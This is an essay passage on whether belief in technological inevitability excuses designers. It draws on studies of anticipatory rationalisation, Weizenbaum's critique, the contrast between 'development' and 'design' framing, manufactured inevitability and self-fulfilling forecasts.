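The finding that people behave worse by their own standards when they think they are replaceable probably does carry over. The version with a limit of three trades also suggests a remedy, because people held back more when nobody could take over the trades they refused. A company can create the same situation by giving one person the power to stop a feature and making sure a manager can't just ask somebody else to approve it.

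### Learning to like what is coming

People may also come to think better of an outcome because they expect it. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the 2000 American presidential election, varying how likely each candidate seemed to win. In a second study, they asked 203 students about a rise or fall in tuition fees, varying the size and likelihood of the change. When people cared about an outcome, they rated it as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if they didn't want it.

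The title refers to two ways of doing this. "Sour grapes" means playing down something good that you probably won't get, and "sweet lemons" means finding advantages in something bad that is probably coming. Earlier surveys had also found that people tend to consider likely events desirable, but that could have been wishful thinking. In this study the researchers changed the likelihood themselves, so the expectation must have influenced the preference.

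In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that people can like a restriction more when they think it is certain and less when they think it is only likely. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Students who also read that the limits would definitely come in liked the idea more than those who read only the experts' view. Students who read that the limits would probably come in, but that officials still had to vote, liked it less. Both effects came from students who drove often. A second study, of 258 Americans, found the same pattern for a ban on using a phone while driving, but not when the ban was in India.

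If this is right, calling a technology "inevitable" instead of "very likely" could turn opposition into acceptance. But the groups were small, and the results are hard to reconcile with the election study, in which people came to like a candidate who was only likely to win. Perhaps people react differently when someone tries to restrict what they do.

*Inaugurating Rationalization* describes three later field studies by Laurin of the same effect, on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. People viewed each more favourably in the days just after it began than in the days before. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin says that once an expected event happens "we immediately start to find ways of twisting our perceptions". Some people may also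 have found the bans less trouble than they had feared, which would be learning rather than rationalisation.

For a designer, this effect could turn an excuse into a justification. Someone who joins a project because it will happen anyway may later come to believe that it is good. The founders of Mechanize believe both that full automation is coming and that it will be good. These studies give people who hold both beliefs a reason to check the second one separately, by asking whether they would still want the technology if they learned it was easy to prevent. The studies don't show that either belief is wrong.

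### Weizenbaum's tranquiliser

The best-known complaint about talk of inevitability comes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which L. M. Sacasas quotes in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (The Convivial Society). Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because people who truly believe in it no longer feel responsible, and he objected that "in fact there are actors."

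The UNICEF experiment supports about half of this. The traders behaved as if they had no objection to cancelling donations, but they could still say that it was inappropriate. They seem to have kept their moral judgment without acting on it. That may be more hopeful than the situation Weizenbaum described, because people who already disapprove of what they are doing might welcome a rule that stops everybody from doing it.

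Weizenbaum also criticised a university official who had defended a decision by asking what good a moral stand would have done. He replied that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself, which can ennoble or corrupt the person who performs it. Like Williams's defence of integrity, this argument doesn't depend on whether a refusal changes anything. A consequentialist would not accept it, but Weizenbaum's advice about courage doesn't depend on it. He thought people need courage most often in small matters, when they fear for their careers or fear somebody with power over them. An engineer who asks in a meeting why notifications are on at night needs that kind of courage, and may get the setting changed.

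Other writers worry more about the questions people stop asking. Abbe Mowshowitz (2008), in *Technology as excuse for questionable ethics*, argues that treating technology as an independent agent gets in the way of solving the problems it causes. Feng, in *Rethinking Technology, Revitalising Ethics*, cites the magazine *Forbes*, which raised the question of whether surveillance technology would lead to tyranny or freedom, then told readers that "the damned thing is practically here". Feng says computer professionals who think this way reduce ethics to writing programs that work, and leave out the question of which programs to write.

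### "Development" and "design"

Neeley and Luegenbiehl (2008), in *Beyond Inevitability*, trace part of the problem to the word "development". Engineers who speak of technological development are usually describing a general trend in which each product is the next step, success means doing the same task more efficiently, and the people involved are anonymous members of a team or company. When engineers speak of "design", they usually mean a particular thing that somebody made, could have made differently and can still revise.

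Their example is Apple's iPod and Dell's computers. The public saw the iPod as an original creation and gave Steve Jobs much of the credit, although later versions were mostly smaller or held more. People thought of a Dell computer as a commodity that got faster and cheaper each year. Yet Dell's staff also had to decide what to put in their machines and where to buy the parts.

Neeley and Luegenbiehl also explain why technology feels inevitable even to people who have never read any theory about it. They draw on the historian Rosalind Williams, who helped run a project to reorganise her university's management. In her account, people start with the parts of a problem that technology can solve quickly, and soon they have to arrange the rest of their work to suit the software. An office clerk really does have to follow the system's rules, even though somebody chose that system a few years earlier.

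They recommend talking about design instead, and say they are making no claim about how technology really develops. The drawback is that talk of design can exaggerate what one person did. A story that credits Jobs alone with the iPod, for example, leaves out the many other people who made it. An engineer who copies a rival's feature has also made a choice, though not an original one. They argue that a change of vocabulary would make engineers behave better, but they did not test this.

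A more reliable habit is to ask who did what. Take an invented but typical sentence: "As social media matured, feeds came to favour content that drives engagement." For Facebook, we can replace it with:

In 2018 Zuckerberg announced a feed that would favour "meaningful social interactions", and his staff gave a long comment thirty times the weight of a like.

The second version is longer, but readers can check it and ask what else the staff considered. They can also see what is missing, such as the name of whoever settled on thirty. Naming people doesn't prove they deserve blame, since they may have had good reasons. Some sentences can't be rewritten this way because nobody made the decision. Thousands of engineers in competing companies helped make camera phones cheap, but none of them decided it, so "camera phones became cheap" is a fair description.

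### Manufactured inevitability

Sacasas adds that people with power can make a technology seem inevitable by making it hard to avoid, which he calls "manufactured inevitability". He cites Ohio State University, which has made AI part of every student's education, and Purdue University, which is making competence with AI a graduation requirement. Companies also add AI features to software through updates that nobody asked for. He finds it curious that people who are so sure AI is coming use so much money and influence to make sure it does.

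Someone can believe that a technology will arrive in any case and, without contradiction, want it sooner or want their own company to sell it. A university may also be right that its graduates will need to know how to use AI. But when it requires students to use a product, the number who use it is poor evidence that they would have chosen it. The same is true when a company adds a feature to everyone's phone and then cites its millions of users.

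The Convivial Society also points out that some people have far more influence than others. A Purdue student who says "AI is inevitable" may be right about their own situation, because they can't avoid it and still graduate. The administrators who set that graduation requirement can't truthfully say the same about their own decision.

### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a prediction about technology can influence the people who build it, and they may then make the prediction come true. Suppose 100 engineers could work on a new product. Twenty would join regardless, and twenty would always refuse. The other sixty would join only if they expected more than half of the 100 to take part, because then they would think refusing was pointless.

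If a forecaster they trust says that 80 engineers will work on the product, the 60 join and the total is 80. If the forecaster says 20, they stay away and the total is 20. Either forecast would be right, and nobody could tell from its accuracy alone that the other would have come true as well.

Ziegler and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling cycle" in the unrestricted UNICEF markets. A trader who dislikes cancelling donations may trade because everyone else seems selfish, and the others may be trading for the same reason. Afterwards, participants in the markets with several trades underestimated how much other people cared about the donations. Employees who watch their colleagues build something may make the same mistake about what those colleagues want.

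How much a forecast matters depends on how many engineers the product needs. If the twenty committed engineers are enough to finish it, the product will exist whichever forecast people believe, and their belief will affect only how soon it arrives and perhaps how well the builders test it. If the product needs fifty engineers, whether it exists at all depends on which forecast people believe.

Investors can have the same effect as the sixty engineers. If they believe a technology is certain to arrive, they fund it, and the money makes it more likely. A founder who has raised money by calling a technology inevitable can't later claim to have had no part in its arrival. But some forecasts have the opposite effect. Frequent drivers turned against a lower speed limit when they heard it was likely, and people who hear that a harmful product is likely may organise to stop it.

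### When the forecast is sincere and true

A defender of designers can accept all of this and reply that none of it shows a forecast to be false. Barnett and his co-founders wanted to recruit engineers, but their claims about the telephone and nuclear weapons are right or wrong whatever their motive was. A motive is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but not a substitute for checking it. Critics have motives too, and it may comfort them to believe everything is still open. Sacasas's claim that "there is no inevitability" is stronger than the history of technology supports.

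People who say somebody else will act are not always fooling themselves. Ziegler and colleagues compared the traders' expectations with those of 41 spectators who saw the same information but had no trades to excuse. Both groups expected about the same amount of trading, and both were roughly right.

Believing that a technology is inevitable does not always make people passive. Wiener went to the car workers' union because he expected automation to come whatever he did. Telling the union that automation might never come would hardly have helped it.

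Denying a true forecast can also waste effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign group can fund only one project. It could try to stop a technology that will do 100 units of harm, with a 3% chance of success, or try to change a feature that accounts for 20 of those units, with a 40% chance. The first project averts 3 units of harm on average and the second averts 8, so the group should work on the feature. Trying to stop the technology would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 8%.

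But that 3% may depend on what other groups believe. If nine other groups have also given up because they think the cause is hopeless, all ten trying together could have a much better chance. Before it settles for changing the feature, the group should ask the others what they would do if it joined them.
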